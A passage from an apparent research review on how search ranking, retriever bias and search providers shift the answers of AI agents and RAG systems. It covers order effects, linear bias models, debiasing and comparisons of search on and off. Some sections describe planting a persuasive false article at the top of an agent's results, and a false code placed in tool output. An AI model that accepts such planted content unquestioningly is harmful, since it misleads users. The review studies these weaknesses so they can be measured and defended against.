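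One instruction told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. Xiao and Yu tried both on five of the affected models and on Sonnet 4.6, with these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Loss from the wrong suggestion | Change when told to seek opposing evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
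|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

For every model that either instruction helped, telling the agent to seek opposing evidence worked better than telling it to read both sides. This makes sense for Luna and Sol, since an agent that has seen only one candidate can follow the instruction to read both sides by reading one document. Telling it to seek opposing evidence makes it search again, and this recovered nearly all of Sol's loss.

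Opening more opposing documents did not always make answers more accurate. When MiniMax M2.5 was told to seek opposing evidence, the share of trials in which it opened such documents rose by 7 percentage points, but its accuracy fell. GLM-5 opened them hardly any more often, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, so the instruction must have changed something other than which documents it opened. The instruction may have made GLM-5 more likely to choose an answer, since without it the model had declined to choose in 22% of trials.

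Xiao and Yu treat these tests as exploratory, and the gains may not carry over to changes in the order of results. Sol gained 40 points here because the instruction led it to documents that its own queries had missed. When the researchers swapped documents, Sol already opened the correcting one in almost every trial but usually still gave the wrong answer. An instruction to read both sides looks more promising for Opus 5, which often didn't open the correcting document.

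### A false article in first place

*The Synthetic Web* describes an experiment on four artificial internets with thousands of articles, in which 43% of the websites had low credibility. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions ten times each, with no practical limit on searching and reading. In the second condition, the researchers added one false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. They wrote it to fit the question and included convincing details, such as invented statistics or the names of nonexistent studies.

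GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The older models o3, o1 and GPT-4o fell by 23 to 32 percentage points, and the two smallest models could hardly answer any questions in either condition. Human accuracy on a sample of the same questions fell only from 98% to 93%.

The agents did not look further in response to the conflict. GPT-5 made 6.5 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.6 with it. It also remained confident, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy rose from about 30 points to 64.

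The fall of 46.9 points combines the effect of adding a persuasive false article with the effect of ranking it first, and this experiment can't separate the two. The comparison condition did not include the article at all. The researchers report results only for first place, although their search tool can place the article at any rank.

A third condition, with the same article in eighth place, would separate the two explanations. If GPT-5 scored about 60% in that condition, most of the damage would come from rank. If it scored about 20%, the article would be nearly as harmful wherever the agent found it, and moving it down the list would do little to protect agents. *The Synthetic Web* hypothesizes that models over-rely on the top result, but its results are equally consistent with a model that believes any detailed article on exactly the right subject.

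The human figures also need care because they come from a small sample of questions in one of the four worlds, and people did far better than GPT-5 even without the false article. Still, GPT-5 lost 72% of its correct answers while people lost about 5%, and a bigger sample is unlikely to remove a gap that large.

### Smaller effects in shopping and citation

Shopping suits such experiments because marketplaces have long records of how people respond to product order. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did. They were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but this effect was smaller than in people. Unlike people, they inspected products in the middle of the list least. This resembles language models' known tendency to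 make less use of information in the middle of a long input than at either end.

Other work on the same task found larger effects. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports strong position biases that differ between models and are hard to remove by changing the interface. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) bases its simulated shopping agents on a 77:23 split in favour of better-placed products, and infers that position mattered eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. The eight-to-ten figure depends on the choice model used to calculate it and on how similar the products were, so it may not hold for agents in general.

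*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that moving a hotel from first to fifth in a list made models 3.7 points less likely to recommend it on average. Position had almost no effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, so the average understates the effect for agents that run on that model.

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) describes an experiment on citations that shows how misleading raw data on rank can be. An agent running GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions using a search tool that returned five pages at a time, with up to 10,000 characters of text from each. It cited 85.1% of the pages it initially saw in first place and 42.8% of those it initially saw in fifth. Someone with only these records might conclude that moving a page from fifth place to first raises its chance of being cited by 42 percentage points.

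But search engines try to put the most useful pages first, so the agent would have cited those pages more often even if order had no effect. To control for this, Selvam and Ghosh found pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact. They froze the record of the agent's searches, swapped the two pages and had the model write the answer again. Across 113 pairs, a page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited in the higher position, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In another 56 pairs, the measured effect was exactly zero, with a margin of error of 5.4 points.

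The wording of the answers also varied by chance. When the model rewrote an answer from an identical record, its decision about whether to cite a given page changed 15% of the time. Layout had a clearer effect than order. A page received half a citation more per answer when its content was presented with headings and lists instead of continuous prose.

This is good evidence that raw citation rates overstate the influence of rank, but it doesn't contradict Xiao and Yu. Both pages in each pair supported the same fact, so swapping them could change which page the model cited but gave it no reason to state a different fact. Freezing the searches also kept the order of results from affecting what the agent searched for next. And a citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the page.

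### Why the effects differ so much

The task explains part of the difference. Order can matter most when a model has no better basis for choosing, as with two fictional names and nearly equal evidence for each. A shopping agent can compare prices and ratings, and GPT-5.4 could cite either page without being wrong. But the task can't explain all of the difference, because models choosing among the same hotels differed by more than 20 points.

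None of the experiments on agents used a question like the one about banning cars, where informed people disagree about how to weigh the facts, and only the studies of people come close. On such a question a model can usually draw on knowledge from its training, which the fictional worlds were designed to exclude, so order would probably have a smaller effect than the 66 points found for MiniMax M2.5. Order might also affect the emphasis of an answer more than its conclusion, and these experiments scored only answers, choices and citations.

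A limited reading budget also seems to increase the order effect, at least for some models. The effect disappeared when Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt, but that comparison changed several things at once, including the balance of evidence the model could see. A better clue comes from an earlier version of their experiment, in which agents could exceed the limit of three calls by sending several at once. Opus 5's order effect was 7 points in that version and rose to 36 points when the next version enforced the limit on every call. For the other nine models, the effect changed by 8 points or less, and not always upwards. Both versions added a document at the top instead of swapping two, so they don't isolate order, but the increase is consistent with Opus 5's tendency to go wrong when it had not read the correcting document.

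Shopping experiments also suggest that agents make worse choices when reading has a cost. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a second study by the same two McGill researchers who compared agents with human shoppers. They tested eight models and found that agents were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price when they had vague instructions and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect details. The study is about how much agents read rather than the order of results, but an agent that inspects fewer products depends more on whatever determines which ones it sees first.

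Letting agents read more does not guarantee a correct answer, however. The agents in *The Synthetic Web* had no limit on how much they could read, but did not read further when sources conflicted. Sol and MiniMax M2.5 read the correcting document within their three calls and still chose the other answer.

The evidence on reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it acts, comes mainly from shopping experiments. Wadi and Ma found that a product's position affected the final choice mostly when models ran at low effort. Higher effort reduced the disadvantage of middle positions in every model that showed this disadvantage. This is encouraging, and developers can easily change the setting, but the result may not apply to deciding which of two conflicting sources to believe, which is harder than comparing products on a list. Xiao and Yu told all their models to think step by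 step and still found large effects.

Newer models are not reliably less sensitive to order. The models in *The Synthetic Web* and the outlier in the hotel test are all now more than a year old, but Xiao and Yu tested more recent ones. They found that the effect was about the same for Sonnet 5 as for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and larger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its faster, less capable counterpart, Luna. Replacing an agent's model could therefore make the agent more dependent on the search engine's ranking, even if the search tool stays the same.

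## Measuring how bias in retrieved documents passes into answers

The experiments on order show that search results can change an answer, but they don't measure how much answers shift for a given amount of bias in the documents. Developers need that measurement to predict or correct the effect. Researchers have estimated it for simple RAG systems, but not yet for web-browsing agents.

### A linear model of bias

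Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, proposed this relationship:

R = s·E + L + ε

R, E and L are averages on the same scale, which the researchers adapted from Kulshrestha and colleagues' work on search bias. Each document or answer scores +1 if it favours one group, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it favours both or neither. On political questions +1 means conservative and −1 liberal, and on gender questions +1 means a woman and −1 a man.

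- E is the bias of the retrieved documents, one per question.
- L is the bias of the model's answers when it gets no documents.
- R is the bias of its answers when it does get them.
- s is the model's sensitivity, or how far R moves when E moves by one unit.
- ε is the remainder, which covers everything else that changes when the system adds a document.

E combines ranking bias and coverage bias. If s is 0.5 and a developer replaces a retriever whose E is −0.4 with one whose E is 0, R rises by 0.2, which means one answer in ten switches sides.

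### The experiment and its slopes

The gender test had 145 questions that the model had to answer by naming one person, such as a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records. In the political test, the model chose between a liberal and a conservative statement on each of 200 questions. In one pair, one statement said that a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers, and the other said that it would lead to job losses. The system retrieved Wikipedia passages for the gender test and documents from a collection of political texts for the political test.

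To vary E, Kim and colleagues retrained GTE-base, a small neural network that matches queries to documents, so that it favoured documents about women or documents with conservative views. They used different amounts and methods of training to produce 60 versions for each test. They then picked 20 versions per test, spread evenly across the range of bias, and paired each one separately with six open-weight models, which made 240 systems.

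One political question was about the role government should play in the move to renewable energy. The original retriever returned a text calling for government purchases of clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the statement in favour of public investment. A retrained version returned a passage on why Republicans prefer free markets, and Llama 8B switched to the free-market statement. Gemma 9B got the same free-market passage and still chose public investment.

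For every model, R rose roughly in a straight line as E rose. Kim and colleagues plot these lines without printing their slopes, but they do give E₀, the document bias at which each line reaches R = 0. They also give R for the original retriever, whose E was −0.43 on the political test and −0.25 on the gender test. If the original retriever lies on the line, the slope is

s = −R / (E₀ − E)

For Llama 8B on the political test, this gives 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.43), or about 0.60. The sensitivities in the table are estimated this way.

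| Model | L, political | R, political | E₀, political | s, political | s, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.05 |

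All six models followed the documents closely on gender. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and jobs, but not to balance the public figures they name. The format may also matter, since a document about an athlete supplies a name that the model can repeat.

Political sensitivity varied far more. It rose with size among the Llama models, which the researchers attribute to larger models being better at following instructions. The political prompt told the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT", so s partly measures how closely the model follows that instruction. Models with a strong lean could still be moved. Mistral leaned heavily to the left without documents, yet it moved much more than Gemma 27B, which had no lean.

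The political values of E are less certain than those of R. GPT-4o-mini labelled the documents. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human judges 60% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 64% of the time. Random labelling errors would pull the measured E towards zero and make s look larger than it is.

### Why the component biases don't predict the total

Llama 8B had a political bias of −0.85 without documents. With retrieved documents, the bias of its answers (R) was −0.50, so they leaned less to the left even though the documents also leaned left, at −0.43.

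In the linear model, the remainder has to absorb the difference:

ε = R − L − s·E = −0.50 + 0.85 + 0.43·s = 0.35 + 0.43·s

For any positive s, s·E + L is below −0.85, so ε must exceed 0.35. When s is 0.60, ε is about 0.61, which is more than twice the size of the documents' contribution (−0.26) and has the opposite sign.

Kim and colleagues attribute ε to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents. But a shift this large looks systematic. A likely reason is that any document, whatever its lean, replaces part of the model's own judgment. If so, a weighted average should fit better than a sum:

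R ≈ s·E + (1 − s)·L

This prediction is within 0.1 of the measured R for all six models on the political test. It fails on the gender test, where it is about −0.25 for Llama 8B and the measured value was −0.62. Some of the retrieved passages may have mentioned both sexes or neither. Such a passage scores 0, but the model usually names a man when given one.

The slope is still useful for predicting changes in R, which doesn't require L or ε. If a developer moved Llama 8B from the original retriever to a neutral one, R should rise by 0.60 × 0.43, from −0.50 to about −0.24. But an auditor has to test the combined system at least once, because measuring the model and the retriever separately and adding the results would give a badly wrong level of R.

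Skew in the collection had a similar effect to skew in the retriever. Kim and colleagues built small collections with equal numbers of documents on each side, then varied the proportions. With Llama 405B, R changed linearly with the collection's bias, both for the original retriever and for one they had adjusted to bring R to zero. The relationship stopped being linear only for a retriever they had retrained very heavily.

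### Correcting the answers through the retriever

Setting R to zero in the linear model and solving for E gives the document bias that would balance the answers:

E₀ = −(L + ε) / s

For Llama 8B, L + ε is about −0.24, so E₀ is 0.40. If every document were either liberal or conservative, 70% would have to be conservative. E₀ usually leans the opposite way from the model because the model's answers still lean its own way when the documents are balanced. A neutral retriever would be enough only if L + ε were close to zero, as it nearly was for Llama 405B.

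If a developer left out ε for Llama 8B, the result would be 0.85 / 0.60, or about 1.4. The scale ends at 1, so the developer would wrongly conclude that no retriever could balance the answers. Correction is impossible when L + ε is larger than s in absolute size. Kim and colleagues found this for the political answers of Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong lean and low sensitivity.

Correcting the retriever looks practical. Retraining each version took less than two hours on a single graphics processor and didn't require changing the language model or removing documents from the collection. On a standard set of search tests, the original retriever scored 0.526 for the relevance of its top result. The versions that balanced the gender answers scored 0.519 to 0.528, and those that balanced the political answers scored 0.481 to 0.526. A simpler remedy, picking at random from the top eight documents,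 didn't work because most of those eight leaned the same way.

But a correction fits only the model it was made for. Correcting Mistral's answers required documents with a bias of 0.53. If a developer kept the retriever that supplied them and replaced Mistral with Llama 405B, the estimated slope implies an R of about +0.49. The answers would lean as far right as Llama 405B's originally leaned left. Developers change models often, so they would have to measure the bias and adjust the retriever each time.

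The more serious objection is that someone has to choose the target. R = 0 means that the system picks conservative and liberal statements equally often across one set of questions, and search audits disagree over baselines of this kind. *ReFaRAG*, by Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, defends R = 0 by arguing that a system that consistently favours one side may reinforce that side's views and alienate people who disagree. It also concedes that frequency alone is a poor guide to bias on questions where people's values differ. *Fair RAG* (2026) describes a method that builds result lists to approach a target mix of groups and can switch to other definitions of fairness, but a developer must still supply the target.

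Balancing the average also doesn't make each answer balanced. At an E of 0.40, a user who asks Llama 8B one question gets one document, which may be entirely one-sided. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is partly a factual question, but a retriever adjusted this way would favour conservative texts on it regardless of the research. The correction is easier to defend for the gender questions, where a famous woman and a famous man are equally correct answers.

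### Several documents at once

Most RAG systems and agents read more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each position in the list its own weight:

R = w₁·E₁ + w₂·E₂ + … + w<sub>k</sub>·E<sub>k</sub> + L + ε

E₁ is the average bias of the documents in first place, and w₁ is the model's sensitivity to that place. The equation assumes that the documents' influences add together.

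The weights show how sensitive a model is to the order of documents and, separately, to their overall mix. Suppose a model reads two documents, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 0.2 and L + ε is −0.2. With a conservative document first and a liberal one second, R is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. Reversing the order makes R −0.5. Swapping two opposed documents changes R by twice the difference between their weights, so ranking bias would not affect a model with equal weights. That model could still be very sensitive to coverage bias, because shifting every document by the same amount changes R by that amount times the sum of the weights.

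To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues controlled the bias at each position using a method from *ReFaRAG* that avoids retraining the retriever. They divided the collection into two groups, retrieved relevant documents from both, and filled each position from the first group with probability *m*, which makes the expected bias there 2*m* − 1. They tested lists of two, three and five documents on Llama 8B, Gemma 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For lists of five, three levels of bias at each position gave 243 combinations. They fitted the weights to four-fifths of the combinations and predicted R for the rest.

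On political questions, the predictions accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in R. On gender questions, they accounted for about 99% with two documents but were less accurate for some models with longer lists, falling to 40% for Gemma with five documents. The paper's abstract reports successful prediction in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, topic and list length, but gives no threshold for success. The researchers' correction also brought the measured R within its target in 17 settings, so the abstract's figure may refer to that.

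Llama gave early documents the most weight on both political and gender questions. Qwen weighted all positions about equally on political questions but favoured later ones on gender. Fixed weights like those in search audits are therefore a poor match for some models. Llama's pattern may not hold for newer models, since Xiao and Yu found almost no order effect in most of the models they tested once all the evidence was in the prompt.

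For five documents on gender, the weights for some positions were negative, so putting more women in one of those positions made the model choose men slightly more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents interfere with one another. Estimation error could also explain the negative weights, particularly for Gemma, whose results fitted the equation poorly.

The study also shows how refusals can distort L. Without documents, Mistral refused to choose on 65.5% of political questions, and each refusal scored 0. Its L was therefore only −0.225, although its bias on the questions it did answer was about −0.65. With one document, it answered every question and R was −0.32. Its answers became more balanced, but comparing L with R makes it look more biased because the refusals had pulled L toward 0. A separate concern is that documents led the model to take sides on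 questions it would otherwise have declined.

### Reranking and its cost in relevance

Zhao and colleagues then used the weights to choose documents. Their method, FARO, takes the 20 most relevant documents for each question and scores every document *i* in every position *p*:

score = Rel<sub>i</sub> − (μ / n)·w<sub>p</sub>·a<sub>i</sub>

Rel is the document's relevance, *n* is the number of questions, and *a* is +1 or −1 depending on which group the document favours. The number μ sets the direction and strength of the method's effect on the answers. For each of 81 values of μ, FARO finds the best assignment of documents to positions for every question. It then keeps the most relevant selection for which the linear model predicts an R between −0.1 and 0.1.

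These are the measured results with three documents. A relevance of 100% means the selected documents were as relevant as the top three of the 20 candidates, and 0% means they were only as relevant as the bottom three.

| Model | R, political, before and after | Relevance kept | R, gender, before and after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.240 → −0.060 | over 99% | −0.755 → −0.082 | 93% |
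| Gemma 9B | −0.175 → −0.140 | 100% | −0.468 → −0.096 | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.360 → 0.040 | 91% | −0.623 → −0.041 | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.470 → 0.050 | 81% | −0.645 → −0.082 | 84% |

FARO corrected Llama's political answers with almost no loss of measured relevance. Llama is sensitive to the order of the documents, but FARO's relevance total ignores order, so the method could move a document from first place to third without lowering the total. The measured loss is therefore smaller than the loss would be for a model or reader who relies on having the best document first. Qwen weighted the positions about equally, so FARO had to replace documents instead of rearranging them.

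Gemma's political answers missed the target because the linear model wrongly predicted that the most relevant documents already met it, so the method kept those documents. With five documents, the gender answers of Llama, Gemma and Mistral also missed the target, with Gemma's still at −0.25.

Correcting the gender answers was generally harder because the collection held fewer suitable documents. The collection consisted of Wikipedia introductions to historical figures and had a bias of −0.49, or about one woman for every three men. Llama's answers were nearly balanced without documents, at −0.07, but shifted to −0.80 with one document, the same as the retriever's bias. This shows that a skewed collection can override a fairly balanced model, although the task made that easy. The model had to choose between two named people, such as Plato and Susanne Langer, based on a text that was usually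 about a man.

### How far the results apply to agents

All of these tests forced the model to choose a side or name one person, so R doesn't measure emphasis. Results for open-ended writing are less consistent. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) had Llama 3 8B continue unfinished texts about different social groups, with and without retrieved documents. Wikipedia text reduced the overall bias in sentiment from 4.91 to 4.26, but raised the score for negative sentiment about religions from 3.15 to 9.32. General web text left that score unchanged, so a single sensitivity value could not describe both collections.

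The results are also weak evidence about current agents. Kim and colleagues tested one model with 405 billion parameters, but most of the others were small, and all were open-weight models that newer ones have since surpassed. If sensitivity rises with the ability to follow instructions, as the Llama results suggest, current models might follow their documents more closely. They might equally be better at recognizing one-sided text.

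The largest gap is that no model in these studies wrote its own queries or chose which pages to open. The researchers set E from outside, whereas an agent partly determines its own E. Suppose a search engine would show a neutral searcher documents with bias G, and the agent's queries and choices shift this by *a* times its own lean, so that E = G + a·L. Substituting this into the linear model gives

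R = s·G + (1 + s·a)·L + ε

The model's lean now affects the answer twice, through what the model finds and through how it answers. Better queries could reduce *a*, but they can't remove every bias in the results. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases in how a retriever represents documents from biases that arise from the match between a query and a document, and concludes that rewriting queries is a limited remedy. Researchers could still estimate *s* for a real agent by giving it two search engines with different values of *G*, as long as it steers both to the same degree.

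## Comparing agents with no search, different search tools and curated sources

Several teams have given the same model different search tools, or none, and compared the answers, but nobody has yet estimated a real agent's sensitivity by swapping its search engine. The teams' comparisons are closer to ordinary use than experiments with supplied documents, because the model often writes its own queries and decides what to read. But they are harder to interpret, since turning search on changes more than the text the model sees.

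### The same models with and without retrieval

Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate. In a control experiment in *CUE-R* (2026), the small model Qwen-3 8B scored 0.58 for correctness on 200 questions with retrieved documents and 0.22 without them.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same access also makes answers more biased in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They tested five small models without retrieval, with a Wikipedia search tool, and with open web search through DuckDuckGo. They built two versions of the web agent, one with the software framework Agno and the other with AutoGen. Another model, trained as a grader, scored every answer from 1 to 5.

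When Llama 3.2 could search Wikipedia, its accuracy score on questions about Wikipedia's contents rose from 2.15 to 2.95. On questions about the wider web, its score rose from 3.30 to 3.59 with one web agent and to 3.68 with the other.

Scores fell on a set of 538 questions about stereotypes, which the researchers adapted from BBQ, a standard test of social bias. A higher score means the answer avoided stereotypes or explained what was wrong with them.

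| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.40 | 3.32 | 2.94 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | 2.22 | 2.88 | 2.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.48 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.28 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.13 |

All five models also did worse with retrieval on a second set of 424 requests. The average of the five models in the table falls from 4.38 without retrieval to 3.13 with Wikipedia, but changes little with the two web agents, at 3.17 and 3.04. Gemma did worse with Wikipedia than with either web agent. Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens from nothing to Wikipedia to the web, but these figures support only the first step. If biased pages were the main cause, we would expect the open web to lower scores clearly more than Wikipedia does.

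The fall in scores is also hard to interpret because it combines more stereotyped answers with more factual ones and fewer refusals. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting and asks which of them is more likely to be the secretary. No search could find a page about that meeting, so the researchers rewrote these questions in a general form, such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An agent that looks up employment statistics and answers "women" is right, but the grader could mark it down for repeating a stereotype without comment. The models also declined fewer questions once they had retrieval, and a well-explained refusal can score highly on this scale.

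### Whether the documents or the task caused the change

A follow-up experiment by Yu and colleagues complicates the idea that agents absorb bias from what they find. They built three Wikipedia agents on Llama 3.2. The simplest ran one query and read one document, and it already showed most of the drop in scores. The second searched four times, retrieved ten documents each time, and did only slightly worse. The third was the same as the second but with improved queries, which raised the share of relevant documents found on a separate retrieval test from 16.8% to 49.7%. Its scores were often a little better than the second agent's but did not return to the level without retrieval.

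They suggest that retrieved text may lead the model to summarize information instead of judging whether a request is reasonable. The agent's instructions to search and answer may also weaken the effect of its safety training. In either case, some of the effect of turning on search would come from the change of task, and would occur even with a perfectly fair search engine. Telling the web agents to consider ethical problems before searching and to check their answers for bias afterwards raised their average from about 3.1 to 3.6, recovering more than a third of the loss. However, the same instructions told the agents to make their queries more neutral, so they may have found different pages.

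The one-document result is weaker evidence for a change of task than it appears. In the linear model from the RAG experiments, one biased document can move an answer as far as ten with the same average lean. There is also no reason to expect more relevant documents to be less biased. The content of the documents could therefore explain both findings. The nearly equal results for Wikipedia and the web are better evidence for a change of task.

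A test with a dummy document would separate the two explanations. The agent would keep its instructions and search tool, but the tool would return an irrelevant text of the same length, such as an article about a bridge. Suppose a model scored 4.4 without search, 3.4 with the dummy and 3.1 with real results. The change of task would then account for 1.0 of the 1.3 points lost and the content for 0.3. A model might ignore an obviously irrelevant text, so it would also be useful to test a relevant but balanced document. Yu and colleagues tried neither document. They tested Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the largest still lost 2.0 points on the BBQ questions with Wikipedia, compared with 2.9 for the smallest.

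In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) found with Claude Opus 5 that choosing the right control can reverse a conclusion. The model had to report the colour code assigned to an item, and Bronder planted a false code in the conversation. The model repeated the false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool returned it in a record, and in none of the 22 scorable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. In a second run four days later, the model repeated it in 7 of 24 trials with the tool record and none of 24 with the assistant message. These results appear to be good evidence that models defer to tool results.

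Bronder then told the model in advance to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in ordinary text, and varied which of them held the false code. The model repeated the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from the text. The earlier comparison had apparently used a kind of message that the model didn't treat as evidence. In a separate run where the model could check the code with a reliable tool, it did so in all 144 conversations and always answered correctly. The task is artificial, and the model had no other information, so these rates are weak evidence about contested questions. But they show that comparing search with no search is a poor way to isolate the effect of search, and that it is better to compare search with giving the model the same text by another route.

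### A change of verdict on medical treatments

Changes in yes-or-no answers are easier to interpret than stereotype scores. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 health questions to an agent built on Qwen3-8B, with and without search. They focused on obscure questions with no settled answer, which are more likely to bring up poor sources. Turning search on changed the agent's yes-or-no position on 46 of the 1,000 questions. The researchers read these answers and found that the agent had often become more accepting of risky or unproven treatments after reading anecdotes or low-quality pages. In a separate sample of 8,933 highly ranked results, they classed 4.3% as coming from content farms or similar sites.

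Only 46 in 1,000 answers changed, and some of those might have changed on a second attempt without search. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured this kind of random variation on a different task. When asked twice in a row whether a US president's action had helped or harmed the country, Gemini Flash gave opposite verdicts in almost 4% of cases, while the Claude models did so in less than 1%. Chance could explain anything from a few of the 46 changes to most of them.

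The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so if, for example, 35 of the 46 had gone towards accepting a treatment, chance would be a poor explanation. Dong and colleagues say only that shifts towards acceptance were frequent, without giving a count. The result is a plausible example of search making a verdict worse, but it comes from a small model tested on questions chosen to be difficult.

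### No such test of political or moral opinions

No 2026 study appears to have compared a web-browsing agent's answers to the same contested political or moral questions with search on and off. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether search shapes an agent's values, and it would be cheap to run. The closest work is the RAG research by Kim, Zhao and their colleagues, but the models in it did not run their own searches.

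*MillStone* (2025) measured how far models' positions on contested issues moved when the models were given arguments about them. All the models moved on some issues, and Grok 3 moved much more than most. Every model that took the full test also kept its position on some issues even when the arguments were one-sided. If this holds for arguments that agents find for themselves, a biased search engine would affect an agent's verdicts on some subjects and not others, and an average over all subjects would hide the difference.

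Vasilyev measured the opinions of consumer chatbots that can search the web, though the interfaces gave no control over when they searched. For 30 days in September and October 2026, five set-ups of Mistral, Gemini and Claude rated 40 actions by the last four US administrations. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, and two different set-ups asked on the same day gave opposite verdicts on an action only 4.3% of the time. We would expect more disagreement if the verdicts depended heavily on the search engine. But the chatbots may have answered mostly from training or found much the same pages about such famous events, and three of the five set-ups were Claude models.

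The same experiment showed that a chatbot's behavior can change during a study, which can distort comparisons between search on and search off. The company behind the Mistral chatbot replaced the system in the middle of the month, and the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 on a scale from −5 to 5. Two settings of Claude Opus 5 also became markedly more neutral on five days in September, with no announced change. A researcher who tested Mistral without search in the first half of the month and with search in the second would have wrongly attributed the effect of the replacement to search. Alternating the two conditions within each day would avoid this problem.

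The form of the question also affects which political positions models take. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and then had them vote on 48 real referendums, using the government's official information. The researcher supplied all the information, and the models never searched. On the questionnaire, eight leading models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centre party. On the referendums, they agreed with the centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The different answer scales may explain some of the change, but a model's position on the questionnaire also failed to predict how it voted. A test of search that used only questionnaire statements could therefore find an effect that doesn't carry over to concrete decisions, or miss one that does occur in them.

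### One agent with three search providers

Swapping one search tool for another avoids much of the problem of changing the task, because the agent searches in every condition. This comparison was not possible in the audit that found similar topics in Copilot's answers and Bing's results, because Copilot always used Bing.

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, May 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 100 difficult factual questions using Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl in turn. Selvam and Ghosh, who also ran the GPT-5.4 citation experiment, kept the instructions, the other settings and the tool for opening pages the same. A second model judged whether each result contained enough evidence for the correct answer.

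| Out of 100 questions | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Search results alone contained enough evidence | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Enough evidence appeared only after opening a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent tried to open at least one page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| A result contradicted the correct answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |

The agent's accuracy was similar with all three providers (first row), but it saw good evidence in Brave's results for almost twice as many questions as in either of the others'. Brave also returned about three times as much text as Firecrawl, which may account for much of its lead in evidence. With Firecrawl, the agent saw enough evidence for only 19 questions but answered 26 correctly, so at least 7 correct answers must have come from parametric knowledge, piecing together partial evidence, or luck. An agent can therefore reach similar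 accuracy with different providers while relying to different degrees on what it finds.

The agent also answered different questions correctly with different providers. It got 44 questions right in at least one of the three runs, but only 10 in all three. This suggests that the provider determines which questions an agent can answer, but Selvam and Ghosh ran each provider only once, and repeated runs with one provider would also differ. The combined total would be about 25 if all three runs succeeded on the same questions, and about 58 if each run had an independent 25% chance on every question. The observed 44 lies between these, and only repeated runs with a single provider could show how much of the variation comes from changing the provider. The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference of about nine questions between providers.

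The agent often answered wrongly even when it had seen good evidence. One question asked how many seasons of a television show Blake Shelton won between 2015 and 2023. In the Brave run, one snippet listed the five winning seasons, but others nearby repeated that he had won nine altogether, and the agent answered nine without opening a page. With each provider, the agent got more than 50 questions wrong even though the text of the correct answer appeared somewhere in what it had seen.

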